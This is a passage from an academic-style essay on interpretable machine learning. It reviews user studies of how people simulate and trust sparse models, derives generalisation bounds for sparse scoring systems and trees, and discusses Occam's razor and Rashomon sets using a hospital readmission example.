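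A third objection concerns domain knowledge. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. A model is more comprehensible than another if users make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from their prior knowledge, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. A rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is comprehensible, but nobody who knows about weather would believe it. The paper also cites a 2013 review in which Freitas points out several drawbacks of using model size as the only measure of interpretability.

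A model can conflict with domain knowledge and still predict well. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because those patients received more aggressive treatment. Using the model to decide who needs treatment would have been dangerous, because asthma patients would have received less of it.

### Predicting what a model will output

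Simulatability is the easiest of these properties to test. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and participants either saw its coefficients (a "clear" model) or did not (a "black box").

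The two-feature model was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

Both models explained 82% of the variance in prices. For ordinary apartments, the researchers picked ones where both models predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000. Differences in behaviour between the groups therefore had to come from how the screen presented the model, not from its predictions.

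The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of the four groups and in a fifth group that had no model. After ten practice apartments, they saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, then saw it, and finally estimated the real price. If $m$ is the model's prediction, $u_m$ the guess at it and $u_a$ the participant's own estimate of the price, the two main measures are

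$$\text{simulation error} = |m - u_m|, \qquad \text{deviation} = |m - u_a|.$$

People who saw the clear two-feature model had the lowest simulation error. Their error was about 0.9 standard deviations below the average of the other three groups (calculated from $t = -12.06$), which is a large effect. In the second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to resemble typical American ones, the gap was about 1.0 standard deviations.

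In both experiments, people were worst at guessing the output of the clear eight-feature model. They did better when the same model's coefficients were hidden. Showing the coefficients therefore helped when there were two and hurt when there were eight, although the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data. These results are good evidence that sparsity helps people simulate a visible linear model.

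To compare types of model, Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people and analysed the results of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had made a full effort. Each participant worked out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of three neurons, all trained on artificial data with two, three or five inputs. A worksheet led participants through the arithmetic for the regression and the network. For each model, they then had to give the output after a small change to one input, without blanks for redoing the calculation. Guessing would give 50% on either task.

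| Model | Correct output | Correct after a change | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

On the network, performance after a change was indistinguishable from guessing. People took longer on models with more operations, whatever the type of model, and some spent over half an hour simulating a network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. The regressions and networks each covered a narrower range of operation counts, which may have hidden a trend.

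These figures weaken the claim that anyone can compute a sparse model's output by hand. No regression in the study had more than five inputs, and participants had a worksheet, yet more than a third of the answers were wrong. An experienced nurse with a familiar scoring sheet might do much better, but the study did not test that.

Other evidence on size is mixed. Slack and colleagues describe six earlier studies by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in total, in which more complex rule sets slowed people down but did not significantly affect their accuracy. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) note that several surveys found simple measures of size to be a poor guide to how comprehensible a classification tree is.

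Predicting a model's output is also only one part of understanding the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) acknowledges this but uses prediction as its measure of understanding. In its experiment, making explanations moderately less correct lowered participants' accuracy, but fully correct explanations did not guarantee high accuracy.

### Following good predictions and catching bad ones

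In each of the first three apartment experiments, participants deviated from the clear two-feature model about as much as from the eight-feature black box, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to follow the small, clear model more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence in the small model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this did not affect their estimates.

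The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a measure that takes account of what participants thought beforehand. They priced all twelve apartments before hearing about any model, and revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. With $u_1$ and $u_2$ as the first and final estimates, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

which is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. Again there was no significant difference between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box.

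Having any of the models was still much better than having none. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients strayed furthest from the model's predictions and made the largest errors, which is one sign in favour of sparsity. Like the result on simulation, this finding comes from an unplanned analysis.

To test whether people catch mistakes, the researchers included apartments that the model badly overpriced. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model values it at

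$$1{,}050{,}000 + 726{,}000 - 260{,}000 = \$1{,}516{,}000,$$

because it adds \$350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. One might expect that people who can see this coefficient would spot the problem. Instead, they corrected the prediction less than people with a black box did, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. For a less peculiar apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the difference in deviation was not significant.

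The third experiment found no such harm. The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment, and that writing down a price beforehand had made them look at it properly. They tested the first part in a fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model. The harm returned, at about 0.35 standard deviations, but essentially disappeared when the researchers warned participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

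The harm came from displaying the coefficients, not from sparsity. The researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on how well people corrected mistakes. But sparsity did not prevent the harm either, since displaying just two coefficients was enough to cause it.

The participants were members of the public using one kind of model in one domain, and doctors or data scientists may behave differently. Those given the two-feature model could also see six facts that it ignored, so they may have thought it too crude. Being able to read a model can still help someone check it before it is used. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented their awkward apartments by looking at the bathroom coefficient and working out where the model would fail, which they say would have been harder with a black box.

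### Comparing models and accepting explanations

People might also use explanations to choose between two models. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people bar charts of the most important features in two models of Airbnb prices, and asked which model would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and the test was on New York listings. The number of features shown, which ranged from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect on whether people chose correctly (estimate 0.02 on the log-odds scale, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06).

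The experiment varied how much of an explanation people saw, not how many features the model used. The task was also very hard. Participants chose correctly 54.2% of the time with charts from lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and 54.8% with charts of random numbers. If people learn almost nothing from the charts, shortening them can hardly change the result. The study is better evidence against relying on feature charts to choose between models than against sparsity.

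The content of a short explanation seems to matter as well as its length. *Clarity* (2026) studied concept bottleneck models, which detect named concepts in an image and then classify the image from them. Participants saw up to 70 concepts, coloured by whether they supported or opposed the prediction, and judged whether the model was right. Models that scored well on the paper's own measure of clarity produced displays in which a few relevant concepts, such as a bird's plumage, dominated the decision.

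Shorter explanations lose their advantage when people are asked which explanation they find more convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed online workers pairs of rules, one short and one long, that applied to the same or a similar number of cases. The rules concerned traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and poisonous mushrooms. Across five experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments. They showed no preference for the shorter rules, and in two of the four domains they weakly preferred the longer ones. A possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

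The researchers chose topics that participants could read about but not judge as experts, so the answers reflect how convincing a rule sounded. People may prefer longer rules and still make more mistakes when applying them. If some of that preference comes from a fallacy, a hospital should not add conditions to its rules just because staff prefer longer ones.

People say they find simpler rules easier. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) simplified small equations learned from four financial datasets in steps, starting by dropping weak terms and ending with a tally of points for and against. Dropping the weak terms barely reduced accuracy. The 36 respondents rated the simplified versions as easier, but which version they would want to use depended on their profession. The sample was small, and the survey recorded stated preferences rather than actual decisions.

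### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of sparsity can accept all these results and still argue that a model must be small for people to understand it, even if being small is not enough. Slack and colleagues treat their own tasks as a similar minimum requirement. They hold that a model should not be called interpretable if people cannot work out its output, but that passing this test proves little more. Fürnkranz and colleagues likewise hold that people must comprehend a model before they can check it against what they know, and that it must pass this check before they will find it plausible.

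The reply is convincing for simulation but weaker for other purposes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable methods, includes additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results. Such a model can have far too many curves for anyone to compute a prediction by hand, yet a doctor who wants to know how age affects its predictions can look at the curve for age alone. Similarly, a patient who asks about one prediction from a large tree with short paths needs only one path. Whether sparsity is necessary therefore depends on whether the reader has to follow the whole model or only part of it.

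If the hospital does require staff to understand the whole model, $H_I$ is a subset of the class of sparse models. Any upper limit on the capacity of the sparse class then also applies to $H_I$, but the best model in $H_I$ may have a higher risk than the best sparse model. For example, the best model with five variables may depend on an index that nobody on the ward can explain, which would exclude it from $H_I$.

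## How sparsity shrinks the class and tightens generalisation bounds

The easiest way to bound the capacity of a sparse class is to count its members, which works when every coefficient must be a small whole number. Hospitals already use such models, called scoring systems. One of them, CHADS2, assesses the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat, giving 2 points for a previous stroke and 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older. In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, Ustun and Rudin (2015) note that doctors built CHADS2 by hand, and propose learning such systems from data instead.

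### The bound for a finite class

Take one rule $h$, fixed before anyone draws the sample. Its empirical risk is an average of $m$ independent zeros and ones, and the expected value of that average is the risk. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average falls far below its expected value:

$$P[R(h) - \hat R(h) > \varepsilon] \le e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 5,000 cases, for example, the risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than 2 percentage points with probability at most $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%.

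The union bound extends this guarantee to every rule that the algorithm might pick. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

$$P[\text{some } h \in H \text{ has } R(h) - \hat R(h) > \varepsilon] \le |H|\, e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and taking logarithms gives $2m\varepsilon^2 = \ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)$. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

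$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. Doubling the number of models adds about 0.7 to the numerator, so even a very large class can have a useful bound.

### Ten coefficients out of a thousand

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 variables, 5,000 past cases and coefficients from −5 to 5, and wants 95% confidence. Ignoring the offset, each coefficient has 11 possible values, so the unrestricted class has $11^{1000}$ members, and $\ln|H| = 1000 \ln 11 \approx 2397.9$. With $\ln(1/0.05) \approx 3.0$, the bound on the gap is

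$$\sqrt{\frac{2397.9 + 3.0}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.49.$$

Now allow at most ten nonzero coefficients. There are $\binom{1000}{10} \approx 2.63 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten variables, and each of the ten coefficients has ten possible nonzero values. Models with fewer than ten terms add only about 0.1% to the total, so

$$\ln|H_{10}| \approx \ln\binom{1000}{10} + 10\ln 10 \approx 53.93 + 23.03 \approx 76.95,$$

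$$\sqrt{\frac{76.95 + 3.0}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.089.$$

To get the same figure for the unrestricted class, the hospital would need about 30 times as many cases, or 150,000.

More than two thirds of the 76.95 comes from choosing the variables. If doctors had named the ten variables before anyone looked at the data, the class would have $11^{10}$ members and the bound would be 0.052. Letting the algorithm search for the variables raises it to 0.089.

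### The theorem for SLIM

Ustun and Rudin's method, the Supersparse Linear Integer Model (SLIM), uses a penalty instead of a hard limit. It chooses whole-number coefficients $\lambda$ from a finite set $\mathcal L$ to minimise

$$\hat R(\lambda) + C_0 \|\lambda\|_0,$$

where $C_0$ is the most training accuracy the method will give up to remove one coefficient. (A second, tiny penalty only removes common factors from the coefficients.) A penalty normally leaves every model in the class, but here it implies a hard limit that is known in advance. Setting all coefficients to zero costs at most 1, because the empirical risk cannot exceed 1. A minimiser therefore never pays more than 1 in penalties, so it has at most $1/C_0$ nonzero coefficients. Ustun and Rudin prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every minimiser satisfies

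$$R(\lambda) \le \hat R(\lambda) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H_{C_0}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}, \qquad \mathcal H_{C_0} = \{\lambda \in \mathcal L : \|\lambda\|_0 \le \lfloor 1/C_0 \rfloor\}.$$

The limit of $1/C_0$ is loose. To guarantee at most ten nonzero coefficients, the hospital would have to set $C_0 = 0.1$ and accept losing up to 10 percentage points of training accuracy for each variable it removes. A penalty of 1 point per variable ($C_0 = 0.01$) is more plausible, but the theorem then allows up to 100 nonzero coefficients and the bound rises to 0.24, even if the fitted model uses only eight.

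Another of their theorems is meant to reduce the count by including only coefficient vectors without a common factor, since doubling every coefficient leaves the predictions unchanged. The printed formula gives too low a count. When the only allowed values are −1, 0 and 1, it counts a single model, although every nonzero vector qualifies. Even a correct count would hardly help, because only about 1 in 10,000 of the hospital's scoring systems with ten nonzero coefficients has a common factor.

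### Real-valued coefficients

Counting fails when coefficients can take any real value, because even a class with one coefficient is then infinite. The VC dimension takes the place of the logarithm of the count. For the class $C(k)$ of linear classifiers without an offset that use at most $k$ of $d$ variables, Abramovich and Grinshtein (2017), in *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression*, prove that

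$$k \log_2\!\left(\frac{2d}{k}\right) \le \mathrm{VCdim}(C(k)) \le 2k\log_2\!\left(\frac{ed}{k}\right).$$

For $d = 1000$ and $k = 10$, the lower bound is $10\log_2 200 \approx 76$ and the upper bound is $20 \log_2 271.8 \approx 162$. Without the sparsity limit, the VC dimension is 1,000.

The proof of the upper bound follows the two steps of choosing the support and fitting the coefficients. Suppose the class shatters $V$ patients, so that it produces all $2^V$ labellings. There are at most $(ed/k)^k$ supports of size $k$. Once the support is fixed, the classifiers have VC dimension $k$, and a standard result called Sauer's lemma limits them to $(eV/k)^k$ labellings of the $V$ patients. Multiplying the two gives

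$$2^V \le \left(\frac{ed}{k}\right)^k \left(\frac{eV}{k}\right)^k \le \left(\frac{ed}{k}\right)^{2k},$$

where the last step uses $V \le d$. Taking logarithms gives the upper bound. The last step is crude, and solving the first inequality numerically lowers 162 to about 130.

The lower bound shows how much an algorithm can fit just by selecting variables. Consider three patients and four variables with these values:

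| | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Variable 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient B | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Patient C | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A model with a single nonzero coefficient can produce all eight labellings of these patients, by picking one of the four variables and a sign. With $k$ coefficients, the construction uses $k$ separate groups of variables and patients, one for each coefficient. (It is exact only when $d/k$ is a power of two. With 100 variables in each group it handles seven patients per group, or 70 in all.)

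The factor $k\ln(d/k)$ is not just a by-product of the proof. Abramovich and Grinshtein show that, for some sets of patients, every learning method has a worst-case excess risk of at least a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{k \ln(ed/k)}{m}},$$

even when the outcomes really follow a logistic regression with $k$ nonzero coefficients. (The excess risk is the extra risk over the best possible classifier.) They also give a method that reaches this rate without knowing $k$, provided that no patient's probability of the outcome is too close to 0 or 1. It adds a penalty proportional to $k\ln(ed/k)$ to the usual fitting criterion, which is roughly the VC dimension of the sparse class. If every patient's probability also stays at least $h$ away from one half, the excess risk can fall at the faster rate of $k\ln(ed/k)/(mh)$.

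### Decision trees with few leaves

The same kind of count works for decision trees. Suppose each of the 1,000 variables is a yes-or-no question and a tree has eight leaves, and hence seven questions. There are 429 shapes for such a tree, $1000^7$ ways to fill in the questions and $2^8$ ways to label the leaves. The product is about $1.1 \times 10^{26}$, with logarithm 59.96, so the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{59.96 + 3.0}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.079.$$

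This count also covers trees with fewer leaves, because splitting a leaf into two with the same label doesn't change any prediction. The number of tree shapes with $L$ leaves is the Catalan number $\frac{1}{L}\binom{2L-2}{L-1}$. Each extra leaf adds about $\ln(8d)$, or 9, to the logarithm of the count. For trees with 100 leaves, the bound is 0.30.

For numerical variables such as age, the hospital has to fix the possible cut-offs before seeing the sample. Ten cut-offs per variable give 10,000 questions and raise the eight-leaf bound to 0.089, the same as for ten-term scoring systems.

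Limiting only the number of variables restricts trees less. A tree on seven yes-or-no variables can have 128 leaves and compute any function of those variables, and the generalisation bound for that class is 0.11.

### Faster rates for L0-constrained ERM

The bounds so far hold for every model in the class at once. In *Generalization Bounds for High-dimensional M-estimation under Sparsity Constraint*, Yuan and Li (2020) study ERM with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients and look for better bounds on the model it returns. Their results concern general losses, such as squared error, rather than the share of wrong predictions.

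They first find that this method can have a smaller generalisation gap than ERM with an L2 penalty, which shrinks coefficients by penalising the sum of their squares. This result assumes that a model with $k$ nonzero coefficients minimises the risk over all linear models, that the noise is well behaved, and that the loss is strongly convex on sparse models, meaning that it rises at least quadratically when a few coefficients move away from their best values. The expected gap then shrinks in proportion to $k\ln d/m$, while the known bound for the L2 penalty shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$.

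Second, they show that the worst gap over all sparse models in a bounded region is of order $\sqrt{k\ln d/m}$, compared with $\sqrt{d/m}$ without the sparsity limit. This holds for any loss that does not change too steeply with the coefficients, even if the loss is not convex and the true model is not sparse. The sample size must also lie between $k\ln k$ and $k^{10}$, up to constants and logarithms.

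In their third result, the rate no longer depends on $k$. If the loss is strongly convex on sparse models and some sparse model has nonzero coefficients that are all well above the noise level, the algorithm almost always selects the same variables, even after one case in the sample changes. The expected gap is then of order $1/m$.

Leaving out all constants, the rates for the hospital's 1,000 variables, ten coefficients and 5,000 cases are:

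| Method and conditions | Rate | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All linear models, worst gap | $\sqrt{d/m}$ | 0.45 |
| At most $k$ coefficients, worst gap | $\sqrt{k\ln d/m}$ | 0.12 |
| L2 penalty, expected gap | $1/\sqrt m$ | 0.014 |
| At most $k$ coefficients, sparse truth, expected gap | $k\ln d/m$ | 0.014 |
| At most $k$ coefficients, strong signal, expected gap | $1/m$ | 0.0002 |

The advantage over the L2 penalty appears only when $m$ exceeds about $(k\ln d)^2$, which is 4,800 here, so at 5,000 cases the two are roughly equal. Yuan and Li attribute the faster rate mainly to strong convexity, so sparsity alone does not explain it. The loss on hospital data may well not be strongly convex. If two laboratory values are nearly identical, shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the loss, and the constant in the bound becomes very large. The bounds on the expected gap also assume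 that the algorithm finds the sparse model with the lowest empirical risk, which can be computationally very hard, whereas the bound on the worst gap holds for any sparse model the algorithm returns.

### Choosing the sparsity level from the data

A hospital rarely knows in advance that ten is the right number of coefficients. Structural risk minimisation lets it choose the number after seeing the data, but this adds a term $\ln(1/w)$ to the numerator of the bound, where $w$ is the weight the hospital gave that sparsity level beforehand. If all 1,000 levels get equal weight, the term is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, which raises the bound for ten-term scoring systems from 0.089 to 0.093.

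Suppose the best system with ten terms errs on 12% of the training cases, and the best with 40 terms on 9%. Adding the penalties gives:

| Terms | Training error | Total with 5,000 cases | Total with 500,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 + 0.093 = 0.213 | 0.12 + 0.009 = 0.129 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 0.09 + 0.163 = 0.253 | 0.09 + 0.016 = 0.106 |

Structural risk minimisation prefers ten terms with the smaller sample and 40 with the larger one.

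*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* points out that dividing up a class in this way can strengthen or weaken the guarantee, depending on where the best model lies. Its example uses linear and quadratic classifiers, whose capacities are close. For the hospital's scoring systems, the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. If the hospital gives half the weight to systems with at most ten terms and half to the unrestricted class, the bound for a ten-term system is 0.090. If the algorithm returns a system with more terms, the bound of 0.49 rises by only 0.0001.

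The theory gives no reason to order models by their number of nonzero coefficients in particular. Any other sequence of classes fixed in advance would get a guarantee of the same form, including one that starts with models that use all 1,000 variables. The reason for starting with the sparsest models is the belief that good models are likely to appear early in that order.

A simpler way to choose $k$ is to train one model for each sparsity level and compare them on held-out cases. With 50 models and 2,000 held-out cases, the finite-class bound applies to a class of just 50 members:

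$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 50 + \ln 20}{4000}} \approx 0.042.$$

This is less than half the bound for ten-term systems, and it does not depend on how many variables the algorithm searched, but obtaining it takes 2,000 cases away from training.

### Limiting the size of coefficients instead

The usual substitute for an L0 limit is a limit on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Unlike an L0 limit, it controls capacity without lowering the VC dimension. Dividing all the coefficients of a linear classifier and its offset by the same positive number leaves its predictions unchanged, so every linear classifier has an equivalent that meets the L1 limit.

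An L1 limit matters when the loss depends on the size of the score as well as on its sign, as in logistic regression. The Rademacher complexity is then the relevant measure. To match random labels as well as possible under an L1 limit, a model would spend its whole budget on the single variable that happens to fit them best. The class is therefore no better at matching random labels than $2d$ one-variable models, one for each variable and sign. If the limit is $\Gamma$ and all variables lie between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most

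$$\Gamma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{m}},$$

or about $0.055\,\Gamma$ for the hospital. The number of variables again appears only in a logarithm, but the number of nonzero coefficients doesn't appear at all. A limit of $\Gamma = 1$ allows a model with 1,000 coefficients of 0.001, which nobody could follow, and excludes one with a single coefficient of 2. An L0 limit of ten does the opposite.

Predictive guarantees for such substitutes are therefore weak evidence that a model will be readable. Abramovich and Grinshtein prove that Slope, a relative of the lasso that penalises the largest coefficients more heavily, attains the best possible rate if the variables are not too strongly correlated. But in their data example it kept 32 variables. They add that predicting well and identifying the right variables are separate problems that need different penalty settings.

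### Curves instead of coefficients

Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees*, extend the idea from coefficients to curves. Their network, SparXnet, adds up $K$ curves, each represented by a small neural network:

$$F(x) = \beta + \sum_{j=1}^K \theta_j f_j\!\left(\sum_{u=1}^d W_{ju}\, x_u\right).$$

The weights $W_{ju}$ for each curve are positive and sum to 1. Training gradually lowers a setting called the temperature, which shifts nearly all the weight onto one input. In a test with one relevant and two irrelevant inputs, the relevant one received a weight of 0.9999995. A doctor can then plot each curve against the single variable it uses.

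If no curve is steeper than $L$, the number of cases needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $KL^2$, up to logarithmic factors. It grows linearly with the number of selected features, $K$, but only logarithmically with the total number of features. It does not depend on the number of weights in the small networks, because a curve of limited steepness has little capacity however large the network that produces it.

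Ledent and Liu describe the bound as non-vacuous compared with standard bounds for neural networks. That is reasonable as a description of how the bound scales, but its constants are very large. With ten curves, 1,000 inputs, 5,000 cases and every other constant set to 1, their formula bounds the excess risk at about 900, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Bringing the bound below 1 would take around 80 billion cases.

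The theorem also does not require sharp selection. Positive weights that sum to 1 have an L1 norm of 1, so the logarithm of $d$ can appear in the bound even when none of the weights are zero. A network whose ten curves each take an average of all 1,000 inputs would have the same bound.

### From a smaller class to better predictions

The unrestricted system may still predict better than the sparse one, even though the bound on the gap between its training error and its risk is 0.49, compared with 0.089 for the sparse system. Suppose the sparse system errs on 20% of the training cases and the unrestricted system on 5%. With 95% confidence for each, their risks are at most 29% and 54%. Guessing with a coin would achieve 50%, so the 54% bound is useless as a guarantee. But it is not evidence that the unrestricted system predicts badly, and that system's actual risk could be 8%.

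The smaller bound makes it possible to detect failure from the training error. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* calls this "what you see is what you get". If the best ten-term system errs on 40% of the training cases, the hospital can conclude that the class is poor and try another. For the unrestricted class, the training error is hardly informative. Testing on held-out cases also detects failure, and with a tighter margin, so the bound matters most when data are too scarce to set any aside.

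Any class of the same size would have the same bound, even if its members were unreadable. If a computer drew $2.6 \times 10^{33}$ random scoring systems with 1,000 nonzero coefficients each before anyone saw the data, ERM over them would also have a bound of 0.089. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who made this point in 1978. Pearl linked a model's credibility to its simplicity, but added that "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis", because an arbitrary set of the same number of models would have given identical results.

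Computer scientists nevertheless often cite such bounds to justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The best-known example is the 1987 paper "Occam's Razor" by Blumer and colleagues, which measures the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of its description. Only a few hypotheses have short descriptions, so a class of simple hypotheses must be small, but a small class need not contain simple ones. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann used this asymmetry to construct an "anti-Occam" algorithm, which selects from small classes of complex hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) accepts the 1987 theorem but denies that it supports the classic form of the razor, which concerns choosing between a simple and a complex hypothesis that fit the data equally well. It adds that Blumer and colleagues probably never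 meant to show this.

Experiments show that the simplest hypothesis that fits the training data is not always the most accurate on new cases. *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* describes a 1994 study in which Murphy and Pazzani compared decision trees that all fitted the training data perfectly. On several artificial tasks, the simplest trees were less accurate on new cases than slightly larger ones. Murphy later found that preferring small trees worked well when the true rule was simple, and preferring large trees worked well when it was complex. These results are compatible with the bounds, which limit the generalisation gap for a whole class and do not rank the hypotheses within it.

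*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) goes further and finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. The argument in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* does not depend on that belief. The argument is only that anyone who wants a guarantee for ERM must keep the class small. A hospital that expects 300 variables to matter can accept this and still decide that the guarantee is not worth the loss of accuracy.

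The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objects to measuring the class at all. In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, he argues that methods of this kind over-penalise large classes, because the same model should have a different expected error depending on how the algorithm found it. Two variants of an approach that accounts for the search significantly improved the accuracy of a program that learns rules. If the hospital tests only 50 scoring systems from a list it drew up beforehand, the finite-class bound is 0.026, however many other systems exist. The calculation is harder for an ordinary search, which uses the data to decide what to try next, because the list then depends on the sample.

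Domingos accepts a weaker form of the razor. If two models generalise equally well, there may be other reasons to choose the simpler one, such as interpretability or lower computing requirements. This version doesn't depend on a generalisation bound, but it applies only where a sparse model is about as accurate as the alternatives.

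## When a sparse model can match an unrestricted one

If some sparse model predicts as well as the best model in the whole class, a hospital loses no accuracy by choosing it. The accuracy it might otherwise lose is the increase in approximation error, $R^*(H_I) - R^*(H)$, which generalisation bounds do not limit. Searching for a good sparse model can take a lot of computing, so it helps to know beforehand whether one is likely to exist.

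### Counting the good models

The statistician Leo Breiman observed that a dataset usually has many different models of about equal accuracy. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models whose empirical risk is within a margin $\theta$ of the lowest in the class, and the Rashomon ratio as the share of the class that belongs to it:

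$$\mathrm{Rash}_\theta(H) = \{h \in H : \hat R(h) \le \hat R(\hat h) + \theta\}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{|\mathrm{Rash}_\theta(H)|}{|H|}.$$

If the best readmission model misclassifies 12% of the training cases and $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 13%. For infinite classes, the set is measured by volume instead of by counting models. The true Rashomon set is defined with risk instead of empirical risk, and its margin is $\gamma$.

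Their first theorem assumes that both classes are finite and that at least one simple model, a member of $H_I$, lies in the true Rashomon set of $H$. Then, with probability about $1-\delta$, the best simple model on the training data satisfies

$$R^*(H) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H_I| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}} \;\le\; \hat R(\hat h_I) \;\le\; R^*(H) + \gamma + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For the hospital's ten-term scoring systems and 5,000 cases, the training error is at most 9.0 percentage points below the best risk in $H$, and at most 1.7 points plus $\gamma$ above it. But the assumption already implies that the approximation error is at most $\gamma$. Nobody can check the assumption, because it concerns the unknown risk.

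To argue that the assumption is plausible, Semenova and colleagues suppose that the simple models are a random sample from $H$. If a share $r$ of all models is good, the probability that $s$ random models include no good one is at most $(1-r)^s$. A 99% chance of including one therefore takes about $4.6/r$ simple models, or 460 if $r$ is 1%. (One table in the paper lists supposedly sufficient values of $r$ that are about 100,000 times smaller than the paper's formula requires.) They call the example artificial, but suggest that real simple classes may be spread evenly enough through larger ones for the example to be informative.

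Another theorem relies on distances between models instead of chance. It assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within distance $a$, and that moving a distance $a$ changes the loss by at most $Ka$, for some constant $K$. At least one good simple model then exists whatever the size of the set, because the best model in $H$ has a simple model within distance $a$, whose loss is at most $Ka$ higher. Every ball of radius $a$ that fits inside the set also contains a simple model, so a larger set gives the doctors more simple models to choose from, and they may find one that uses only variables they trust.

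The argument therefore depends mainly on the assumption that simple models come close to complex ones. The paper lists results from approximation theory that support this assumption for various classes. One result concerns approximating a function of $d$ variables with a constant on each cell of a fixed grid of $N$ cells, where the error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$. Halving the error takes twice as many cells with one variable, but 1,024 times as many with ten. A model with few cells can be accurate if only a few variables matter, but this result doesn't guarantee that for ten.

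### Similar scores as a hint

Semenova and colleagues tested these ideas on 38 classification datasets, most with 15 to 25 features. They trained logistic regressions, single decision trees, support vector machines, random forests and gradient boosted trees. The last two combine many trees, and in boosting each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They could not measure the Rashomon set of all five classes together, so they sampled 250,000 decision trees of depth seven for each training split and estimated the share whose training accuracy was within 5 percentage points of the best.

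Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms performed within about 5 points of one another, and training and test accuracy also differed by at most about 5 points. Where the ratio was small, the algorithms sometimes scored alike and sometimes very differently, so similar scores only hint at a large Rashomon set. The paper still recommends using them because they are easy to obtain. Comparing scores is also useful in itself, because if a logistic regression or a small tree already matches the boosted trees, the hospital has found a fairly simple model of the same accuracy.

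The ratios that counted as large were around $10^{-37}$ or $10^{-38}$ per cent. At $10^{-37}$ per cent, a random sample would need about $5 \times 10^{39}$ simple models to be likely to contain a good one, but the hospital has only $2.6 \times 10^{33}$ ten-term scoring systems. Chance therefore cannot explain why good simple models turned up in these experiments, and simple models must be much better than typical members of the larger class.

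A margin of 5 percentage points is also generous. If 15% of patients are readmitted and the best model errs on 12%, a rule that predicts "no readmission" for everyone errs on 15% and therefore belongs to the Rashomon set.

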